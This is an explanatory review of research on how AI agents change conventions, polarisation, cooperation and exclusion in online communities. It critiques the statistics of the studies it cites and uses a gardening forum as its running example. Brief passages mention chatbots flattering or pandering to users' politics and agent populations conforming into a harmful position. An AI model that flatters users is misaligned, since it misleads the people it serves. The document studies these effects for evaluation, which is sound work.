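The most detailed experiment on how agents change a shared way of speaking used measures of this last kind. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, a platform paired the participants at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each participant described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

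Chen and colleagues varied the agents' share of the group from 0% to 75%. They measured the strength of the consensus as the average similarity between all pairs of descriptions in the last round.

| Agents | People | Final consensus | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | about 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | about 0.59 | −14.5% |
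| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | about +4% |

Compared with the all-human group, agreement was slightly higher when a group included a few agents, much lower when agents made up a third or a half of it, and about the same when they made up three-quarters. The groups with 3 and 18 agents had similar levels of agreement, but their descriptions had almost nothing in common, so measuring only the strength of the consensus would miss most of the difference between them. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. A language model rated how much each description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.802 in the group with 3 agents and 0.050 in the group with 18.

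### Whose consensus it was

Chen and colleagues therefore measured authorship separately from strength. One measure compares each participant's last description with the other side's average description in round 1, before anyone had adapted. In the group with 3 agents, the agents moved further towards the people than the people moved towards them, though with so few agents the difference was not significant. In the groups with 8 or more agents, the people moved further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them.

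Another measure compares how much agents and people contributed to the early use of words that survived. The team took every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds and counted how often agents and people used it over three rounds, starting with the round in which it first appeared. They then divided each side's count by its share of the group. Suppose agents make up a third of the group and use "rabbit" 4 times in those three rounds, while people use it 8 times. The adjusted counts are 4 ÷ (1/3) = 12 and 8 ÷ (2/3) = 12, so the word scores 12 / (12 + 12) = 0.5, which means neither side contributed more than its share.

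When agents made up a third of the group, the average score for words was 60.7%. Chen and colleagues compare this with the agents' 33.3% share of the group, but the score already adjusts for that share, so it should be compared with 50%. Agents had more influence than expected from their share, but not the nearly twofold influence that a comparison with 33.3% implies.

The team calculated the same score for concepts by grouping descriptions with similar objects, attributes and relations. They then divided the concept score by the word score, so a ratio above 1 means that agents shaped the ideas more than the wording. The ratio was 0.60 when agents made up a third of the group, 1.24 at half and 1.27 at three-quarters, where the concept score reached 100%. Agents therefore seem to have supplied vocabulary when they were a third of the group, but the way of seeing the figure only when they were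 half the group or more.

The agents had two advantages. They all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were much closer together than the people's were, and they changed their wording less than people did in the early rounds. Chen and colleagues tested the second advantage by changing the agents' instructions in new groups where a third of the members were agents. Agents told to keep their own wording reduced the consensus by a further 9.6%, but more than doubled the ratio of concepts to words. Agents told to imitate their partners left the consensus about the same and lost influence over the concepts. When a smaller model ran the agents, consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725, so the damage when a third of a group is agents depends heavily on which model the company deploys.

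In a questionnaire afterwards, people agreed less with their group's final description in the group with 18 agents than in the group with 3. In groups where agents were at most half of the members, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but this reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents.

The experiment studied a convention, not a social norm, by Bicchieri's definition. Participants earned money by matching each other, so they had a selfish reason to agree, and the analysis does not cover whether anyone thought a partner ought to say "rabbit". The experiment shows how agents might change a forum's vocabulary, but not whether members would come to disapprove of the old words.

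### One group for each share of agents

The participants in this experiment had spent 40 rounds copying each other, so they were not independent, and the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, the drop with a third of agents has a z-score of −12.3, which would almost never arise by chance among independent participants.

The participant counts in Chen and colleagues' study imply that each condition had a single group. The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, and agents brought each total to 24, the size of one group. The three extra conditions each had 16 people and 8 agents, which again makes one group of 24. Across all eight conditions, the human participants add up to 127, the number recruited.

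As in the example of two forums with 1,000 newcomers each, the p-values therefore can't show that another group with the same share of agents would do the same. If the standard deviation of the final consensus across similar groups were 0.08, the standard deviation of the difference between two groups would be about 0.11. The rise of 0.06 with 3 agents would then be unremarkable, and even the drop of 0.16 with 8 agents would be only 1.4 standard deviations.

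Chen and colleagues' method of calculating consensus may make the p-values even smaller. To remove differences in personal style, they subtract each participant's average over all rounds and add back the group's average. These two steps cancel across the whole group, so the consensus score stays the same. But they make the participants look more alike, which would shrink the standard errors if the tests used the adjusted scores.

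The dip in the middle is still more believable than the rise at 12.5%, because it appeared more than once. Seven groups had either no agents or agents that ran on the larger model. In four of them, agents made up a third or a half of the group, and all four ended with a weaker consensus than the other three. If the share of agents made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 35 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the team used the same scores to decide which shares counted as intermediate. The rise with 3 agents comes from comparing one group with one other. Running ten groups at each of the five shares would take 790 people, which is feasible for an online experiment, and would allow a test that counts each group once.

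### When an AI label changed almost nothing

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports much less alarming results. The study analysed 236 people who had played a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token returned 0.375 to the person who gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole. Unlike the description game, this game creates the kind of conflict between private and shared interest that social norms exist to solve.

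Some groups were told that the fourth player was an AI, and others were told it was a human. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the previous round's average. After each round, players saw only the group's total.

Contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40, whatever the label. The estimated effect of the AI label was −0.40 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95. Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens. They report that they had preregistered their hypotheses but not this test or its 5-token limit.

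Mutzner and colleagues also measured norms more directly than Chen and colleagues did. Participants rated how appropriate it was to give various amounts on a scale of 1 to 4, like Krupka and Weber's, although Mutzner and colleagues mention no payment for matching other people's ratings. Giving nothing scored 1.3, giving 50 tokens 3.21, and giving 75 or 100 about 3.45. The median participant expected others to give 40.8 tokens, close to the 41.0 they actually gave, and thought that others expected 45.6. These answers differed little between the labels, as did cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma played afterwards to test whether the norm persisted.

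This study has a milder version of the same statistical problem. The analysis treats the 236 people as independent, although they were in only about 80 groups and everyone in a group saw the same label. If contributions within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the confidence interval would widen to roughly −4.4 to 3.6, and the conclusion would still hold. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval would extend to just below −5.

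The finding about the bots' strategies is weaker because the main analysis adjusts for how much the others gave in the previous round. A generous or selfish bot would influence people through those contributions, so the analysis can't measure the full effect of the bot's behaviour. However, the unadjusted averages for the three strategies also largely overlapped.

### Why both results can be right

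The two experiments varied different things. Chen and colleagues varied the number of agents and, in some groups, how the agents behaved. Participants read their partners' sentences one at a time and could copy them. Mutzner and colleagues mainly varied a label. There was always exactly one bot, and it wrote nothing. Its contribution was shown only as part of a total, so a player who saw a low total could not tell whether the AI or a person was responsible.

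Every group in the second study contained a bot, including those that believed all four players were human. The comparison therefore measures the effect of knowing that an agent is present, not the total effect of adding one. An agent could change groups a great deal, but the comparison would show no difference if the change were the same whether or not players knew about the agent.

Labels may matter more when people can see who did what. Participants in the description game were less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI, and people in Harrell and Traeger's experiments later cooperated less if they believed their first partner had been a bot. The forum agent is closer to these cases than to the anonymous pot, because its name appears on every post. An experiment could test this by varying the label and the number of agents independently, and by showing some groups individual contributions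 and others only totals.

### Agents that develop conventions of their own

A forum might eventually have several agents from different companies, all built on the same model. Their shared preferences could then matter even if no agent shows a preference when tested alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested groups that contained only language models. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

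Groups of 24 agents agreed on a single letter, and for three of the four models this took about 15 rounds. Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. An agent based on Llama 3.1 with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By its third interaction it chose M about 56% of the time, because it reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After playing Q and then M with the same result, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Other agents then saw more Ms, and the small imbalance grew into a consensus.

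These experiments avoid the main weakness of Chen and colleagues' experiment, because running another group of models costs little. Ashery and colleagues ran between 20 and 40 groups for each model in the ten-letter experiment, so they could see how much the groups varied.

They also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent out of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a general figure.

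Convergence among models may be weak evidence about people. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether they recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and repetition as the best move after a match. So the models might have been reproducing textbook results from their training data. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that contamination alone cannot explain their results.

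The objection is strongest against the finding that groups converge at all, which anyone could predict from a textbook. It is weaker against the bias toward M over Q, which no textbook covers. It also matters less for testing before release than for other purposes, because an evaluator who wants to know what several agents will do together on a forum needs to know which convention they will reach, even if the agents learned how to reach one from a textbook.

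### How many agents, and where

The description game suggests that effects do not simply grow with the number of agents. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cooperation using a mathematical model. Simulated people on a network play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Bots occupy random positions and never change. Some bots reward cooperators, while neutral ones give nothing to anyone.

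Suppose that cooperating costs c, gives a neighbour a benefit b, and that everyone has k neighbours. Without bots, cooperation is at a disadvantage if b/c is less than k. Fu and colleagues show that bots that reward cooperators give cooperation the advantage once their share of the network exceeds

p* = (kc/b − 1) / (k − 1).

With four neighbours and a cost of 40% of the benefit, p* is (1.6 − 1) / 3, or 20%. For neutral bots, the required share is 50%. They can help only by separating cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them. Too many bots of either kind break up the clusters in which cooperators support each other, so cooperation peaks at an intermediate share of bots. In the main simulations, which used 800 positions and a somewhat lower cost, that share was between 40% and 50%.

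Chen and colleagues found the weakest consensus at intermediate shares, while this model has the most cooperation there. The results are compatible, because agreement on words and willingness to give something up for others are different outcomes. The model also assumes a simple rule for how people imitate each other and leaves out their expectations, so it describes cooperative behaviour rather than a norm. But if either curve is roughly right, a pilot with a few agents could wrongly predict the direction of a full release's effect, so the company would have to test the share of agents it plans to reach.

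That share is hard to define for a forum. Fu and colleagues place their bots at random, except in some supplementary simulations that put agents in the best-connected positions, and they leave the best placement as an open question. In the colouring game, bots helped significantly only when they held central positions. The forum agent would be one account among thousands, but if it answers every new question, it might write a third of the replies a newcomer reads. The share of replies probably matters more for a newcomer learning what members expect of each other.

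## Polarisation and the narrowing of views: definitions, measures and evidence

Suppose the gardening forum has a long-running argument about weedkiller. Some members want the forum to stop recommending it, and others spray every spring. An agent joining the forum could deepen this division, ease it, or bring everyone to much the same opinion. Common measures of polarisation can fail to distinguish these outcomes.

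Ideological polarisation means that opinions gather into distant camps, with few members in between. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own camp and towards the other. Camps are separated when their members mostly talk to people who agree with them. A forum can have any one of these without the others. For example, old friends may disagree completely about weedkiller and still answer each other's questions, and members with nearly identical opinions may dislike each other.

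### Two measures that disagree

An evaluator asks a forum's members to place themselves on a scale from 1 (never recommend weedkiller) to 5 (recommend it freely). Before the agent arrives, 20% of members choose each point. A year later, half choose 2 and half choose 4. It is not obvious whether the forum has become more or less polarised.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the most familiar measure of spread. The mean is 3 in both surveys. By this measure, polarisation has halved, from (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2 in the first survey to 1 in the second, where everyone is exactly one point from the mean.

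In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index based on a different idea. They assumed that tension grows when people feel distant from those who disagree with them and also have many others on their own side. If sᵢ is the share of members at point i, the index is

P = K × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ^(1 + α) × sⱼ × |i − j|.

The constant K sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how much the size of a camp matters. Both equal 1 in this example. In the first survey, each ordered pair of points contributes 0.2² × 0.2, or 0.008, times the distance between them. These distances add up to 40, so the index is 0.008 × 40 = 0.32. In the second survey there are only two ordered pairs, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 2. Each contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, so the index rises to 0.50.

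The table adds three other possible outcomes and two more measures. The first measure, used in some simulations, is the average distance from the neutral point. The second is the effective number of positions, 1 / Σ sᵢ², which measures diversity and doesn't depend on distance.

| Share of members at points 1 to 5 | Variance | Esteban-Ray index | Average distance from neutral | Effective number of positions |
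|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 2 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 0, 50%, 0, 50%, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 50%, 0, 0, 0, 50% | 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100%, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 100%, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator who calculated all of these measures after a trial could report either a success or a failure from the same survey. Even the choice of exponent, α, in the Esteban-Ray index can reverse the result. With α = 0, the index is the average distance between two randomly chosen members, and it falls from 1.6 to 1.0 between the two surveys. It rises only if α is above about 0.51. The evaluator therefore has to choose the measure and any exponent before the test, based on the harm the company wants to avoid. The Esteban-Ray index, for example, suits a company that fears hostile camps.

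In the last row, all three measures of polarisation are at zero, the best possible score, but four of the five positions have disappeared. If one of those four was correct, nobody on the forum is left to argue for it. A company that reports falling polarisation should also report a measure of diversity.

### Warmth and contact

Surveys usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each camp from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The gap is a respondent's rating of their own camp minus their rating of the other. A member who gives fellow sprayers 80 and non-sprayers 30 has a gap of 50.

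The gap can shrink because the member warms to the other camp and rates it 40, or because they cool towards fellow sprayers and rate them 70. Both changes reduce the gap to 40, but only the first makes the forum friendlier. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans talked with a chatbot presented as a supporter of their own party or the other one, which either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations. But when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, it fell mainly because people felt less warm towards their own side. An evaluator should report both ratings as well as the gap.

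An evaluator can measure separation by comparing the share of replies that cross between camps with the share expected by chance. If two camps are equally large and active, and members reply without regard to opinion, about half of all replies will cross. If only 10% of replies cross, the camps are largely separate. An agent could cause this separation without changing anyone's opinion, for example by summarising the other side's threads so well that members stop visiting them.

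Opinions and feelings can also move in opposite directions. Wang, Anbu Durai and colleagues analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. Liberal-leaning users posted increasingly liberal comments and conservative-leaning users increasingly conservative ones, while the discussion became emotionally more moderate. Because the study is observational, the influence of other political events in the same period is harder to rule out than in a randomised trial. In a 2023 experiment reported by The Decoder, a language model's suggestions for rewording messages made political conversations less divisive without changing people's policy views. An evaluator who measured only opinions would have recorded a harm in the first case and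 no effect in the second.

### A thousand agents that split into camps

Groups of agents can polarise even if nobody tells them to form camps. Piao, Lu and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 agents, mainly with GPT-3.5 (*Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, *Nature Communications*, 8 October 2026). Each network discussed one issue: support for the US parties, gun control or a ban on abortion. Every agent started with one of five opinions from left to right, and 40% started neutral.

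In each round, an agent first wrote a short message supporting its current opinion. It then read another agent's opinion and reasons, decided whether to keep talking to that agent or switch to a random new partner, and wrote a message to persuade its partner. Finally, it read the messages it had received and chose again from the five opinions.

The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on the parties, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Piao and colleagues attribute the split to two processes that reinforced each other. Agents increasingly chose to talk to others in their own camp, until these conversations made up 48.5% to 88.3% of the total, depending on the issue. Within a camp, agents whose contacts were more extreme became more extreme, and those who moved furthest had collected more arguments for their side. Contact with the other camp did not reliably bring agents back towards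 the middle, and sometimes pushed them further away.

The two camps seem to have persisted because the agents chose their own partners. When the researchers replaced the agents' own network with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate. This fits with *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), which simulated nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Each agent tended to follow the majority and also had a built-in bias towards certain positions. Together these tendencies could lock a population into a harmful position, even though each agent behaved well on its own. So the same kind of agent might divide a community or make it uniform, depending on whether the agents can choose whom they talk to.

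The instructions may also have encouraged the split. *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers told each agent to imagine being someone who cares about the issue, and asked it for messages that would persuade itself and then a friend. They never told agents to prefer like-minded partners, but agents that try to persuade each other in every round might well polarise more than agents that help people with practical tasks, such as growing tomatoes.

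### How these agents differ from people, and what reduced the split

Piao and colleagues' agents did not behave like people in every respect. The first simulations produced a much larger left-leaning camp than real populations have. To find out why, the researchers paired agents that already agreed with each other. Some right-leaning agents switched to the left after one conversation with another right-leaning agent, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Agents also contradicted themselves, as when one that was supposed to be neutral declared strong support for the Democrats.

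The researchers then made agents check their own messages and opinions for consistency, and try again if they found a contradiction. The two camps became about equal in size, which suggests that the split itself does not depend on the models' political leaning. The agents resembled a real electorate only after this correction, so an evaluator could not assume that uncorrected agents would predict how a human community divides.

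Once a network discussing the parties had polarised, Piao and colleagues tried five ways to reverse the polarisation over the next few rounds. Telling agents to be open to persuasion reduced it by 11.8%, and adding influential accounts that sent neutral messages to everyone reduced it by 8.8%. Giving agents random partners reduced it by about 3%, letting them receive messages only from moderate opponents by about 2%, and telling them to seek out diverse partners by about 0.5%.

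Of these, the neutral accounts are most like the forum agent, which also writes for everyone. In a separate set of simulations with 100 agents, neutral accounts reduced polarisation by 28.5%, while accounts with left-wing or right-wing opinions raised it.

All five reductions were statistically significant, but the tests compared six successive rounds of one treated network with the same rounds of one untreated network, so the p-values have the same weakness as those from the description game. The measure is also a problem, because Piao and colleagues define polarisation as the average distance from neutral. A network divided between points 2 and 4 therefore scores 1.0, as does a network with everybody at point 4, and an intervention could turn two camps into one without changing the score much.

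The 2025 version called such simulations a useful "pre-deployment test" for agents and asked for further tests that mix agents with people. The published article calls the results of its interventions hypothesis-generating, which better matches the evidence. These results give the forum company a reason to try a neutral agent in a real trial, but they can't show how the members will respond.

### Half people, half agents

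Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, mixed people with agents. They arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each one a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took each position, read the previous statement from that position and those from neighbouring positions, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. One network had 200 people across the eight rounds, another was half people and half agents based on Grok-4-Fast, and a third kind had only agents.

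A language model labelled each statement as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The paper's example grid started with 14 positive and 11 negative statements, which gives a variance of about 0.99. Neighbour correlation measures how closely the opinion at each position matches the average opinion around it.

| Network | Final variance | Final neighbour correlation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
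| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Agents only | 0.36 (average) | 0.33 (average) | 21 |
| Half people, half agents | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1 |

The mixed network had the lowest variance, which Gaubert and colleagues describe as the lowest polarisation, but it reached that variance after its negative statements disappeared. With none left, a variance of 0.20 corresponds to 18 statements of one remaining kind and 7 of the other. The high neighbour correlation is just as ambiguous. Gaubert and colleagues interpret it as agreement, but it also means that similar opinions were clustered together, which would count as separation on a forum.

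The human and mixed networks were each run only once, so the gap of 0.25 between them might also be due to chance. Judging by the confidence interval, the final variance of the agent-only networks had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs. Gaubert and colleagues call the findings preliminary and plan more runs.

The task encouraged agreement, because participants had to guess what the group would accept. When the agents in agents-only networks had to give their own opinions instead, the average final variance was 0.57. No participant stayed for more than one round, so the experiment shows how statements change as they pass between participants, not how people change their minds.

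### People alone in a synthetic network

A divided discussion can affect people before it changes their opinions. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) reports an experiment in which 122 people, one at a time, joined 30 agents on a simulated social media site. The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Some participants joined a site that the agents had already filled with emotional, confrontational posts from two extreme camps, while others found moderate posts that expressed uncertainty. The researchers also varied whether the site recommended mostly supportive posts, mostly critical ones or an even mixture.

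After ten minutes, people who had seen the extreme posts rated the discussion as more polarised (4.46 against 3.35 on a five-point scale) and more emotional (3.58 against 2.44). They also saw less uncertainty in it and wrote fewer comments (an average of 0.28 each against 0.77). Their own opinions did not change significantly more than the other group's.

A drop in commenting can distort later measurements of polarisation. Suppose opinions on weedkiller are spread evenly over a five-point scale, and half of the members at points 2, 3 and 4 stop posting because the argument has become unpleasant. The variance among those who still post rises from 2 to about 2.6, although nobody has changed their mind. An evaluator who relied only on posts would report that opinions had polarised. The evaluator also has to survey members who don't post, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did in its experiment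 on real social media feeds.

Each participant was the only person on the site, and the agents wrote nothing new during the visit. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a polarised group, but not whether their responses would polarise it further.

### More advertisements, and more alike

Views and ideas can narrow even in work unrelated to politics. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a workspace where both could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had.

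In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker in 40 minutes than people with a human partner. Human raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, where they were shown almost five million times. Overall, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

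To measure diversity, the researchers turned each advertisement's text into an embedding and calculated its cosine distance from the average embedding for its condition. The distance was 0.094 smaller for human-AI teams, so their advertisements were more alike. This similarity appeared only when comparing texts from more than a thousand people who never met but all worked with the same model.

Ju and Aral found that people left more of the writing to an AI partner than to a human one (58% of the text compared with 50%), and that those who delegated more produced less varied advertisements. Teams whose messages stuck to the task did not show the same loss of variety. The study did not randomise how people delegated or communicated, so telling users to work differently might not restore the variety.

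The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show whether the agent narrowed people's ideas or a human partner broadened them. Two people may produce unusual advertisements because they argue about them. The measure captures how typical each advertisement was, not how many distinct ideas the teams produced. The human-AI teams made 50% more advertisements per worker, so a client might still receive more distinct ideas from them.

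### The case that assistants moderate opinion

Some commentators expect AI to reduce polarisation. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that people who replace some of their scrolling with a chatbot should see better sources and less extreme material. In Kotran's account, social media feeds amplify the extremes because they reward engagement, whereas a chatbot answers the question it is asked, and its developer needs it to be accurate because businesses pay for accuracy. Kotran also argues that chatbots are becoming a common source of information, with a quarter of American adults now using them daily.

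The idea that chatbots moderate people's political views became prominent in March 2026 through an analysis by Burn-Murdoch in the *Financial Times*. The analysis used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) published a critique that called it questionable at best. Kotran describes the analysis as a simulation, so it is better evidence of what chatbots would say to people with various opinions than of whether those people would change their minds.

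Experiments with people provide better support. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults talk with a chatbot in two experiments. Chatbots that listened actively did more to reduce hostility towards political opponents, and left people more willing to talk to others who disagreed with them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) also reports less hostility between parties after contact with AI, in a series of studies that includes a longitudinal experiment.

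In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), a chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect was still there a month later. The developer had instructed it to move people towards the midpoint of the scale, which few assistants on the market are told to do. A second experiment covered immigration. The chatbot, paid human persuaders and a fixed text each reduced polarisation by about 10 points, so the arguments may matter more than the technology.

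These results make it plausible that a well-designed agent could calm the weedkiller argument. But the experiments measured individuals after private conversations, so they don't establish the total effect on a forum. Ordinary assistants may also flatter their users. *Designed to Agree*, an article on chatbot design, cites a study in which social platforms were nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make people doubt their beliefs. An evaluator could check the forum agent for flattery with the method of *AI Pandering* (2026), which has language models pose as users with different politics and tests whether a chatbot tells them different things.

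Chatbots that make people's views more moderate could still produce the two camps in the worked example. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, the *Financial Times* analysis found that Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. If people on the left used one kind of chatbot and people on the right used the other, an evenly spread population might gather at points 2 and 4. Only users who started in the exact centre would have become more extreme. The variance would have halved, but the Esteban-Ray index would have risen from 0.32 to 0.50.

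## Exclusion: who stops being heard, answered or chosen

A person or subgroup is excluded when they lose the chance to take part, get an answer, be chosen or influence the result. Members can lose one of these chances and keep the others. A newcomer to a gardening forum may post every day and never get a reply. A regular may get friendly replies to every suggestion, but the moderators never adopt any of them. If everyone who objects to weedkiller stops posting, the forum will look less divided, but only because one side of the argument is missing.

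An agent can exclude people even if it treats everyone alike. Suppose a few patient members of a community used to help people who struggled with English, but stop visiting because the agent now handles most questions. The people who relied on them have lost that help, even though the agent treated them fairly. Biased output is a different problem, which graders can find by reading one answer or comparing two. For example, they would notice if the agent gave worse advice when a question was written in broken English.

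Exclusion also differs from voluntary withdrawal, in which a member could still take part on the same terms but prefers not to. An evaluator can tell them apart by asking what would happen if the member came back. A forum member who left for another hobby would get replies as before, while one who left because nobody replied would probably be ignored again.

### Two hard cases

The retired grower left the forum because the agent answered every question first. The grower could still post there, so whether this was exclusion or voluntary withdrawal depends on whether the people asking still read and acted on later answers. If they read the agent's answer and left, the grower could no longer influence anyone and was excluded, despite choosing to leave.

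To find out whether the grower left because people stopped reading their answers or because they were glad to stop, an evaluator could make the agent wait a day before replying in a random half of the forums, and compare how often people respond to members' answers in each half. The grower's departure is a group-level effect in either case, but the remedy depends on the reason. A delay could bring readers back to the grower's answers, but the company has no reason to win back somebody who was glad to stop.

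The other hard case concerns newcomers, who used to learn through small tasks such as answering an easy question or fixing a minor bug. If an agent does all of these tasks, testers can detect the loss only by comparing newcomers with those in a control group, because nobody has refused them anything and they have no earlier participation to compare against. Newcomers as a subgroup have lost a chance to take part if fewer of them become regulars where the agent does the small tasks. The agent has not excluded them if it teaches them so well that just as many become regulars.

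Newcomers can also lose access because of how a community protects itself. In June, the open-source game engine project Godot (2026) announced that anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) would need permission before submitting a new feature. It explained that AI had made pull requests easier to submit, while the number of available reviewers had stayed the same. The rule also applies to newcomers who have never used AI.

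Godot wants these newcomers to start with bug fixes and documentation, and says it wants to keep training future maintainers. But its reviewers have less reason to teach. They found the work rewarding because their feedback might help a newcomer become a maintainer, and they lose that reward if the feedback only goes into an AI tool.

### A measure for each form

Each of the four chances needs its own measure, and each measure can mislead.

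| Chance that people can lose | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| To take part | Share of newcomers who post again within a month; concentration of speaking time | Newcomers may come back only to talk to the agent |
| To get an answer | Share of posts with no reply after two days; share of replies written by people | The agent's own replies change both numbers |
| To be chosen | Times chosen divided by times available, for each subgroup | People who expect rejection may stop applying |
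| To influence the result | Share of each person's stated requirements that the final decision meets | People may stop stating their requirements |

Researchers have found that agents reduced unanswered posts in a student forum, but such a reduction does not show whether people still answer each other. An agent that replies to every post brings the share of unanswered posts to zero on its first day. The share of replies written by people is more informative, though it can exaggerate a loss. If members write 100 replies a week and the agent adds another 100, the share falls from 100% to 50%, although nobody has received fewer replies from people. The evaluator should therefore also report the number of human replies.

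Concentration of speaking time is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. Three people who talk equally score 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. If an agent takes half of the time, one person 40% and another 10%, the score is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. This score combines the agent's dominance with the inequality between the two people. Without the agent, the people's shares become 80% and 20%, which gives 0.68, compared with 0.50 for two people who talk equally. Reporting the agent's share separately from the concentration among people is clearer.

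Averages can hide exclusion. For example, 10% of the forum's questions might come from members who have opted out of the agent's replies, and members might answer fewer questions once the agent is in use.

| Who asked | Questions a month | Unanswered before the agent | Unanswered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who accept the agent's replies | 90 | 27 (30%) | 9 (10%) |
| Members who opted out | 10 | 3 (30%) | 6 (60%) |
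| Everyone | 100 | 30 (30%) | 15 (15%) |

The share of unanswered questions has halved for the forum and doubled for those who opted out. With only ten questions, a rise from three unanswered to six could easily be chance, so the evaluator would need to combine many forums. The evaluator should also name the subgroups before the trial, because someone who checks twenty subgroups afterwards will probably find one that seems worse off, even if the agent had no effect.

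### When an agent does most of the talking

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues studied how an agent affects the talk between people in a small team. Graffius describes the experiment and its limits in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). Sixteen teams had two students and an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and 17 teams had three students. Each team used a text chat to discuss the same moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes.

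Nixon and colleagues used Group Communication Analysis, which compares the meaning of each message with that of the messages before it. A person is responsive if their messages take up what others have just said, and has social impact if others take up what they say. The method can detect that someone is being ignored even when the chat has no formal replies to count. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, had already applied the method to teams with a GPT-4 agent.

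The agent talked more than anyone else in its teams, but its messages carried the least new information. Students in those teams were less responsive to each other than students in all-human teams, and reported less belonging and lower status. The effects appeared early in the session. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of task. In that study, the agent spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, but all-human teams communicated more overall than teams with the agent.

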